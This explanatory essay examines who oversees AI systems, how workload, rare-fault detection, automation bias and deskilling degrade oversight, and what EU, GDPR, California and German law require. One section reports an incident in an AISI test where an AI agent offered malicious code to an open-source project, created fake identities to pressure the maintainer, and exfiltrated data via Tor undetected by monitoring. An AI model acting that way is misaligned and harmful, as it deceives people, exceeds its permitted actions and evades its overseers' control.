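# Who will be the human overseers of AI, and how the role gets degraded

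## What a human overseer does and why the conditions of the job matter

A human overseer of AI is a person assigned to monitor an AI system who can intervene to prevent or correct harm. Overseers work under many job titles, checking systems that rank job applicants, read medical scans, drive cars, sort welfare claims and tutor students. Legislators and companies rely on them to catch problems the engineers missed. Overseers are also workers, with a manager, a wage and a number of cases to finish each day.

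Suppose two equally able people, who know the rules equally well, review the output of an AI system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. The first is a permanent employee who reviews 20 cases a day and has the power to stop the system. The second is a contractor who reviews 400 cases a day against a quota and can only accept or query each recommendation. Over an eight-hour day, the employee has 24 minutes for each case and the contractor has 72 seconds. If an error takes five minutes of reading to find, the employee has time to find it but the contractor does not, a difference that a test of ability would not reveal.

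The two differ in occupational position, which means a job's status, pay, authority, workload, training and prospects. Both are invented, but the second has real counterparts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes an algorithm that Poland's job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to overrule it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

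### Overseers, users and approvers

Many people notice an AI system's mistakes without being its overseers. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress that oversight is deliberate, and that an organisation has to designate someone, train them and give them a place in its structure. A patient who confides in a mental health chatbot may well notice bad advice, but in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 expert seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues count that patient as a user, not as oversight personnel. One person can have both roles. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool is a user, and is also an overseer if the job includes correcting the tool and reporting its faults.

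A person whose approval is merely a step in the process is harder to classify. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test that asks what happens if the person does nothing. When a human is "in the loop", the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when a system acts only once someone approves. When a human is "on the loop", the process runs by default and the person can stop or change it, as when a system acts unless someone vetoes within thirty seconds. The two arrangements can look nearly identical on an office screen, but only the second keeps running when the reviewer is away.

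Baum and Laux conclude that oversight proper is an on-the-loop role, and that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it is a component of the system rather than its overseer. Many organisations would call any mandatory sign-off oversight. Even so, the contractor, whose click is required for all 400 daily decisions, may be overseeing none of them. Moving onto the loop doesn't make the work easier, because it takes away the involvement that helps people pay attention, a difficulty the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983.

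What an overseer can prevent also depends on when they act. In live review, the overseer can act before an output takes effect. Baum and Laux count a batch of outputs that waits overnight for a check as live review, as long as nothing goes out first. After-the-fact review, such as a weekly audit of logs, can only change how the system behaves next time. It scales better, but harm may already have happened. The EDPS adds that when reviewers look only at a sample, people whose cases fall outside it get no check. Baum and Laux also describe a third mode, in which a person sets limits on the system before it runs and revises them later. They expect this to remain workable for AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves and may act too fast or too extensively for anyone to follow.

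### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and identify four conditions a person needs to do that. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are present to a degree that suits the context, so more of one does not make up for the absence of another.

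The overseer needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which intervention would help ("epistemic access"). The overseer also needs the power to affect the system ("causal power"), because someone whose only control is a broken stop button cannot prevent harm. Finally, the overseer needs self-control, which is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, including keeping one's attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, who fails this condition through no fault of their own because the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

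The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk. Employers shape this motivation. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer matched tax records against welfare claims and generated debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override it, but performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review.

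Sterz and colleagues also list factors that help or hinder each condition. The ones that belong to the job, or follow from it, look like this:

| Feature of the job | Knowledge of the system | Power to affect it | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | helps | helps | helps | helps |
| Good job design (motivating, not overly demanding) | helps | | helps | helps |
| Exhaustion | harms | | harms | harms |
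| Time pressure | harms | harms | | |
| Conflicting roles | | | | harms |
| Having to justify one's decisions | helps | | helps | can help or harm |

The last row has a double entry because having to explain a decision can help or hurt oversight. People who must explain themselves may take more care, but if they have to file a report only when they overrule the machine, they may let a bad output pass to avoid the report. The conflict of roles arises, for instance, when a hiring manager must both pick the strongest candidates and check the ranking software for unfairness, but can correct unfairness only by interviewing people the software ranked lower.

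These entries are inferred from psychological research on each factor, and nobody has measured the whole grid on working overseers. Some of the blanks are debatable. For example, a quota is a form of time pressure, and Robodebt suggests that quotas also affect intentions. The grid omits pay, contract type and status, but the EDPS includes them, calling stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours the basis of effective oversight. Its example is the outsourced content moderator, who has seconds to judge distressing material and often no counselling. The example shows bad conditions alongside a demanding task, but it gives no figure for the errors that better conditions would have caught.

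Field evidence on oversight work is only starting to appear. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week. The tutors had autonomy and a manageable workload, but they disliked the repetition, and their main complaint was that they could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. A redesigned screen that let them filter conversations and share them with colleagues reduced the tedium and isolation, but they still doubted their impact. The paper argues that poor work design can itself cause oversight to fail. The study makes this plausible, but it had only eight tutors and measured their experience of the work, so the effect on how many errors overseers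 catch remains unknown.

### Detecting rare faults

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to overseers. The theory describes how people pick out a signal from background noise. Here, a hit is objecting to a faulty output, a miss is letting one through, and a false alarm is objecting to a sound output. The base rate is the share of outputs that are faulty.

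Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's performance into sensitivity, which is how well they can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and the decision threshold, which is how much evidence they want before they object. A reviewer who lowers the threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, with no change in skill. So two equally able reviewers can have quite different miss rates because one has more to lose by objecting.

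People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people searched images for a target. Their miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when the only change was that targets became rarer. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers watching for hazards. Targets can be even rarer in practice, as in North American breast screening, which finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

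Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. The usual account, set out by Caruso and colleagues, is that people who keep being right when they say "nothing there" come to demand more evidence before saying anything else. In several recent experiments, this shift in threshold appeared only when participants received feedback on their answers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) found extra misses even without feedback. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls over 1,420 trials, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of them, and asked on a quarter of the trials whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. Both mechanisms may be at work, and the difference matters for job design because an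 employer can shift the threshold with feedback and incentives but needs shorter stints or more varied work to address mind wandering.

There is some direct evidence for the first kind of lever. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 users of a medical labelling platform sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Some images had known answers, and users received feedback on those. The share of cancerous images among the unlabelled ones stayed at a fifth. When half of the known images were cancerous, instead of a fifth, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Pay also matters. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets improved their detection, though rarity had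 a larger effect.

Adding reviewers does not always reduce errors. In earlier laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up a tenth of the images, and a majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student. Voting increases the chance of choosing whichever answer is more likely, even if that answer is wrong. If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half.

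Two further effects make the problem worse. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists established it with signals that appeared only briefly, so it applies most directly to someone watching a live feed and less clearly to a reviewer whose case stays on screen until dismissed. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Sterz and colleagues point out that the bias is most likely with a reliable system, because it is then rational to focus on other things.

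### What a careful overseer looks like on paper

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of which are faulty. A careful overseer catches 70% of the faulty outputs and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones.

| | 10 faulty outputs | 990 sound outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer objects | 7 hits | about 50 false alarms |
| Overseer accepts | 3 misses | about 940 correct acceptances |

The overseer makes about 57 objections, of which 7 are right, so roughly seven in eight are mistaken. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of objections that are right is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If the same overseer, with the same skill, checked a worse system where 10% of outputs are faulty, about six objections in ten would be right. For even half the objections to be right at the 1% base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about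 0.7%. The 70% hit rate is also optimistic, since research on rare targets suggests it would be hard to keep up when only one output in a hundred is faulty.

This overseer raises about seven false alarms for every fault caught, so is worth having if letting a faulty output through does more than seven times the harm of a needless objection. That condition seems easily met for a wrongly refused benefit or a missed tumour. But to a manager who looks only at the daily figures, the careful overseer will look worse than someone who accepts all 1,000 outputs unread. Accepting everything is right 99% of the time, while the careful overseer is right about 95% of the time, works more slowly and holds up some 50 good decisions.

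At these rates, the employee with 20 cases raises about one objection a day and is right about once every seven working days. Someone in a permanent post could keep the job with that record, if their manager tolerated a week of false alarms. The contractor with 400 cases would raise about 23 objections a day, some 20 of them mistaken. If each took ten minutes to write up, objections would take nearly half the shift, and the surest way to meet the quota would be to stop objecting.

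## Who oversees AI now and what the law asks of them

Official statistics count most people who oversee AI in 2026 under older occupations, such as doctor, engineer, moderator or clerk. The US occupational classification, for example, has no category for AI overseers. Anyone who wanted to estimate their number would have to guess how much of their time people in each occupation spend checking AI, and the total would depend mostly on that guess.

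Seven groups do work that fits the definition of oversight or comes close to it.

| Group | Usual employer | Entry requirement | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, lawyers and caseworkers who sign off AI output | Hospitals, insurers, law firms, public agencies | A licence for doctors and lawyers; agency training for caseworkers | One decision at a time |
| Software engineers who supervise AI agents | Software companies and other large firms | No licence; the employer's own hiring tests | The agents they launched |
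| Remote operators of driverless vehicles | Vehicle operators and their contractors | Varies by country | A vehicle in some systems; in others they only advise it |
| Data raters and content moderators | Outsourcing firms and online platforms | Usually language skills and a screening test | A single post (moderators); nothing directly (raters) |
| Governance and compliance staff | The company that builds or uses the system | No licence; often a background in law or audit | Sometimes a launch, through internal approval |
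| Evaluators | AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits | Research or engineering skills | Their own test runs |
| Open-source maintainers | Often none | None | Whether code enters their project |

Pay varies widely between these groups. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median American lawyer earned $151,160 a year in May 2024, the median software developer $133,080, and the median physician at least $239,200. Those figures cover whole occupations, so they don't show what employers pay for the checking part of the job. The Guardian reported in 2025 that raters, whose whole job is checking, started at $16 an hour, or $21 with specialist knowledge, when they rated the answers of Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic. Working full-time at $16 an hour pays about $33,000 a year, a quarter of the median developer's wage. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who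 labelled toxic text for OpenAI, through the outsourcing firm Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

Raters' work also fits the definition of oversight least well. They score outputs so that engineers can improve a later version of the system, and they usually cannot block the output they are scoring. Content moderators can remove a post, or restore one that software removed wrongly. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications and training. The Act has no matching rule for data raters, although the same outsourcing firms often employ both raters and moderators.

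Remote operators of driverless cars have less control than their title suggests. The robotaxi company Waymo says its remote staff answer queries sent by the car, for instance about whether a lane is closed, while the car keeps control of the driving. Such an operator can prevent harm only if the car sends a query in time.

Governance and compliance staff rarely look at individual outputs. They write the rules for using a system, keep records and advise on whether to launch it, and their power to stop anything depends on the company's approval process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives stronger protection to a related job, the data protection officer. The officer must have expert knowledge and report to the highest level of management, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. An AI governance officer has none of these protections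 unless they are also the data protection officer.

Evaluators test AI systems, often before release. They may work for the company whose systems they test, for a government or for an outside group. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, advertised technical posts in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which puts its evaluators among the better-paid overseers. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan by the AI developer Anthropic to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. All three tasks involve observing and reporting, so someone with authority would have to act on the evaluators' reports to stop a system.

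### How engineers supervise agents

Software engineers have left the fullest record of how they oversee AI, because their tools log each session. In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of its own workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues. By August, AI agents that staff had started in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour the staff worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports a ratio of 19 to 1 in the research organisation. It explains that the researchers added up the hours of all the agents in a session, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that each employee works 40 hours a week.

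*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions passed while an agent waited for human input. The title quotes an employee's description of the job. Another engineer, quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. An overseer in that position has to work out which request matters before dealing with any of them, with little help from the agents.

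The study also estimated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

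At that speed, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through 600,000 of them, less than a tenth. Engineers don't need to read every word, since they can run code to see whether it works, and much of what an agent writes is intermediate material. But they have to choose what to look at, and they will miss a fault in the rest unless a test or another agent catches it.

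Staff have responded by building tools to manage the agents. In the study, this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Hochstein's examples include an agent that sorts requests from other agents, performance reviews for agents, and a loop in which one agent checks another's output.

The 22% supports the claim that managing agents has become a larger part of the job, but it does not measure the share of working time spent on oversight. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* explains that an automatic classifier produced the figure from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. The classifier counted several activities that are not checking, such as writing reusable instructions for agents and documenting working methods. It also left out checking that happens inside an ordinary session, as when an engineer reads an agent's code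 and asks for a correction. The true share of time spent on oversight could therefore be higher or lower than 22%.

The study found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code, when it compared code that the same person had submitted in the same month to the same part of the codebase. That is reassuring, given that each engineer was submitting about five times as many changes as in December 2025. However, people delete or reverse faulty code only after someone notices the fault. If engineers check less closely, some faults will take longer to surface, and this measure won't count them until then.

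Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise in a particular field. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical employees. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

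Anthropic is an unusual employer because it sells the agents its staff feel pressure to use for everything, and its headcount tripled in a year. Wilmers and colleagues suggest it could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It probably is for software companies, but a hospital or a welfare office cannot run its output through a test suite, so checking there may grow more slowly or take a different form.

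### From approving each step to interrupting

A second Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers people outside the company. It drew on millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%.

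Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. In Baum and Laux's terms, the more experienced users had moved from in the loop to on the loop.

Anthropic reads the combination as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that good oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether users catch harmful errors. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Catching a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.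 That is expected if such actions are rare, but it leaves unknown what share of them users catch. The comparison is also between newer and older accounts, so people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the start.

People seem to exercise less step-by-step control over AI agents as the work gets harder. On Anthropic's public interface, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. People are therefore less often involved in the work where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who give agents more independence, may also bring harder tasks.

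The agent itself provides some of the control. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This reduces the overseer's burden when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it gives no protection when the agent confidently pursues the wrong course, as happened in a British test in July 2026.

### The maintainer who refused an agent's code

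Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use and improve. Strangers propose changes, and the maintainers decide which to accept. In a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that funds such work, 60% were unpaid.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an AI agent offered malicious code to a public project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent was attempting a cybersecurity challenge set by AISI, with internet access on and some safety filters off. This was the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of those actions.

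Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was the first to notice that the proposed change contained malware and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent altered its code, argued with Demir in the public discussion, and used a second account to vouch for the first. Demir, who did not know that both accounts belonged to an AI agent, began to doubt the finding. Demir then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer, who uses the name ancaferro, rejected the change.

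AISI's staff had the power to stop the agent, and they ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But AISI had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. The alert came from general network monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. By the time of the alert, some of the agent's activity was up to three days old.

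Nobody with authority over the agent saw what it was doing, and the people who did see it had no authority over it and did not know it was an agent. Neither Demir nor ancaferro counts as an overseer under the definition used here, because they were reviewing code and nobody had assigned them to monitor an AI system. Ancaferro did have full authority to refuse, with no quota to meet and no manager to satisfy, which many designated overseers lack. That helped here, but this is one case, and the volunteer also had the skill and patience to run the code. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

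### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most general legal description of an overseer. Two of its articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions.

Article 14 requires the company that builds the system to design it so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is a modest requirement because knowing about the bias does not remove it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas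 such as policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to describing a job. It specifies no qualification, grade or number of cases, and it leaves the organisation free to arrange its own resources for oversight. An employer could reasonably argue that assigning an overseer 400 cases a day is an internal matter. A regulator could reply that an overseer with 72 seconds per case does not have the necessary support, and no court has settled the point.

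That will not change soon, because the EU has postponed both articles. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028. The deadline for the listed uses, such as hiring and welfare, is 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is August 2028.

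Article 4, on "AI literacy", already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The 2024 text required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who operate AI were sufficiently literate in it. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that organisations must still take measures to support the literacy of staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they need not guarantee that each person reaches a given level. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve a result. An employer that runs a sensible course has probably complied, even if some overseers who took it could not explain how the system fails.

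Article 4 may be the only part of the Act that applies to engineers supervising coding agents, because writing ordinary software is not on the high-risk list. So these engineers, who oversee the most agents per person, have the fewest legal requirements for how they do it.

### When a review counts as human

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

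Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It may not apply if a human takes part, so an organisation can try to escape it by adding someone who clicks "approve". European regulators anticipated this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, which say that the human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, wrote a test of "meaningful human involvement" into statute in 2025.

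Courts have applied similar reasoning. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision, because human involvement was little more than symbolic. That year the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This can still apply when a bank employee signs the refusal letter.

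These tests are more demanding than a rule that a human must be present, because they depend on what the reviewer can do in practice. Their weakness is that a regulator or court normally applies them after a complaint, and a person refused a loan cannot easily find out how long anyone spent on the file. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendments passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

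The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is less well known but does more to protect the reviewer's independence. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for overriding decisions. Poland's job centre advisers had no such protection from managers who discouraged overrides.

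### Two laws that specify who the person must be

California and Germany have each written a rule for one kind of overseer, and both rules describe the person much more precisely than the AI Act does.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, can make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The rule deliberately lets software approve a treatment without a physician, which concentrates expert time on the decisions that hurt patients most.

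A licence does not guarantee a review, though. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with software that grouped claims for denial. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, a licensed physician was involved in every denial. SB 1120's duty to consider the patient's circumstances would prohibit denials made this way, but the law sets no minimum review time, and the physician may still work for the insurer that benefits from a denial.

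A 2021 German law requires the "technical supervisor" of a driverless vehicle to be a human who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve driving manoeuvres. When the vehicle meets a situation it can't resolve, it stops safely and proposes a way to continue, and the supervisor decides whether to allow it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, which is the kind of monitoring people do worst. By Baum and Laux's causal test, approving a manoeuvre is an in-the-loop task because the vehicle waits for the supervisor's decision, while the power to deactivate the vehicle is on the loop.

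A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate in a relevant field such as automotive or electrical engineering, a driving licence for the class of vehicle, and training on the system. These requirements are high for a job that consists largely of answering requests from vehicles. An engineering degree may not help someone judge a blocked junction better than years of driving a bus would, and the requirement makes the post more expensive to fill. But it prevents an operator from giving the role to whoever is cheapest.

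### What the rules fix and what they leave to the employer

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Workload | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Employer must support AI literacy | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority | "Necessary support", no figure | Not covered |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | Enough to change the decision | Power to change the decision | Must consider relevant data, no time set | Not covered |
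| Platform Work Directive | Necessary competence and training | Power to override | "Sufficient" staff, no figure | Protection from dismissal and discipline |
| California, SB 1120 | Licence and relevant clinical competence | Sole power to deny, delay or modify care | Must consider the individual case, no time set | Not covered |
| Germany, technical supervisor | Technical qualification, driving licence, training | Power to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres | No fixed number of vehicles | Not covered |

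Competence and authority appear in nearly every row. Lawmakers can write them down without knowing much about how an organisation runs, and an inspector can check a licence or look for a stop button. Workload is harder to regulate because the right number of cases depends on how difficult they are and how often the system fails. None of these rules gives a figure. Almost all of them omit independence, perhaps because employers would resist a reviewer they could not discipline.

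The contractor who reviews 400 benefit cases a day, and can only accept or query each recommendation, fails the regulators' test under the GDPR because that test requires the authority to change a decision. From December 2027, the agency would probably breach Article 26 as well. If the agency then added only an "overrule" button and a half-day course, the contractor would have both authority and training on paper. The remaining legal objection would be that nobody can consider all the relevant data in 72 seconds, which a regulator would have to prove from the agency's own logs.

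## Deskilling of people who check instead of doing

Most of the rules above require an overseer to be competent, and an employer can comply by hiring someone who already knows the work. The overseer may then spend years checking a machine's work and doing none of their own. Critics of human oversight often warn that this leads to deskilling, a word that covers three separate claims.

Suppose caseworkers in a welfare office used to read each file, decide the claim and write the reasons, but an AI system now does the deciding and writing. This could cause deskilling in three ways. The job may need less skill, because comparing a recommendation with a file is easier than reaching a decision from scratch. The caseworkers may lose skill, so that after five years of comparing they decide cases less well. The employer may also notice that the remaining task needs little training, hire lower-paid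 people to do it, and buy software that only lets them accept or query a recommendation.

Any of these can be true without the others. A newly hired contractor has no casework skill to lose, and a caseworker who still decides some claims by hand might not lose any. Each claim also needs different evidence. The content of a job shows whether the work needs less skill, but only repeated tests of the same people can show whether they have lost skill. A claim about employers needs evidence of how they hire and design jobs.

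### Whether automated jobs need less skill

In the 1950s, many people expected automation to raise the skill that factory workers needed. James Bright of Harvard Business School checked this in 13 of the most automated production systems of the time, including an engine plant, a bakery, an oil refinery and a coal mine, and published the results in *Automation and Management* (1958). The Marxist writer Harry Braverman describes these results at length in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

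Bright ranked machinery on 17 levels, from bare hands to machines that adjust their own action. The required skill rises over the first four levels. A metalworker with a file needs dexterity, and one with a power tool must also know how to set it up and guide it. From the fifth level, the machine takes over more control and the overall skill required falls, most steeply over the top six levels. Bright called this curve a "hump". At the highest levels, the operator patrols the line as "a sort of watchman, a monitor, a helper", and almost every measure of what the worker contributes is at or near zero. Education and responsibility are partial exceptions.

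The hump is a rough average for machines that are working normally. Bright reasoned correctly that a truly automatic machine needs no human help to function normally, but an overseer is there for the times when it doesn't. An employer who bases training on what the operator does on an ordinary day will conclude that the job needs very little training.

Braverman argued that managers cause the decline in skill because separating the planning of work from its execution gives them control over it. With numerical control, for example, a machine tool follows instructions on a tape. Someone else plans the cuts in advance, so the operator no longer needs to know how to make them. Braverman blamed the owners' preference for dividing the work, not the machinery. He thought a small group of workers with engineering knowledge could have run an automatic factory and shared the routine tasks.

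Chemical plant operators were a difficult case for this theory. They read instruments, kept charts and acted on what they saw, which is closer to oversight than most factory work. The industrial sociologist Joan Woodward thought many were highly skilled, because they learned over time to absorb a great deal of information and respond to it. She thought employers hired them as semi-skilled because the usual job categories recognised only manual skill. Braverman replied that employers normally reward intellectual skill more than manual skill, so the operators' low pay probably meant they had little skill. In 1971 even the top class of chemical operators earned less, on average, than the lowest class of maintenance mechanics.

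Pay can't settle this, since Woodward argued that employers had failed to recognise the skill. Training time is better evidence. Braverman reports that continuous distillation and better instruments at a coal-tar distillery in Lyon cut the time needed to train a good distiller from about six months to three weeks. That supports Braverman on the ordinary running of the plant, but it doesn't show how someone with three weeks' training would cope when the instruments were wrong.

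Braverman's thesis drew many replies. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, criticised its theory, evidence and methods, using the computerisation of clerical work as the main test case. Shoshana Zuboff argued in 1988 that new technology reduces craft skills but makes greater conceptual demands on workers. Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, described deskilling as a local, short-term effect within a long-term rise in skill.

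The broader data give Braverman little support. In *A Portrait of the Relationship between Mechanization and Work*, Adler and Borys (1994) used 1980 US census data on 20.3 million manufacturing employees. Work in more mechanised industries was more demanding in some respects and less in others. When they weighted each aspect of work by the wages it commanded, they found a slight net upgrading. Spenner (1983), in *Deciphering Prometheus*, found that studies of the whole economy showed little net change in skill, while case studies showed large changes in both directions.

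However, an industry's average skill level can rise while its monitors' jobs require less skill than before, if the same machines also create jobs for engineers. The critics make a good case that automation doesn't deskill work in general, but Bright could still be right about the people who monitor the machines. Adler also noted that many automated jobs combine long training with boredom, a combination Bainbridge had already explained.

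### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. It argues that designers who consider the operator unreliable try to automate the operator's work, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may be inexperienced again, and the same worry applies to pilots' manual flying. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing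 what happens, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on those skills for a while, but their successors would have no chance to learn them.

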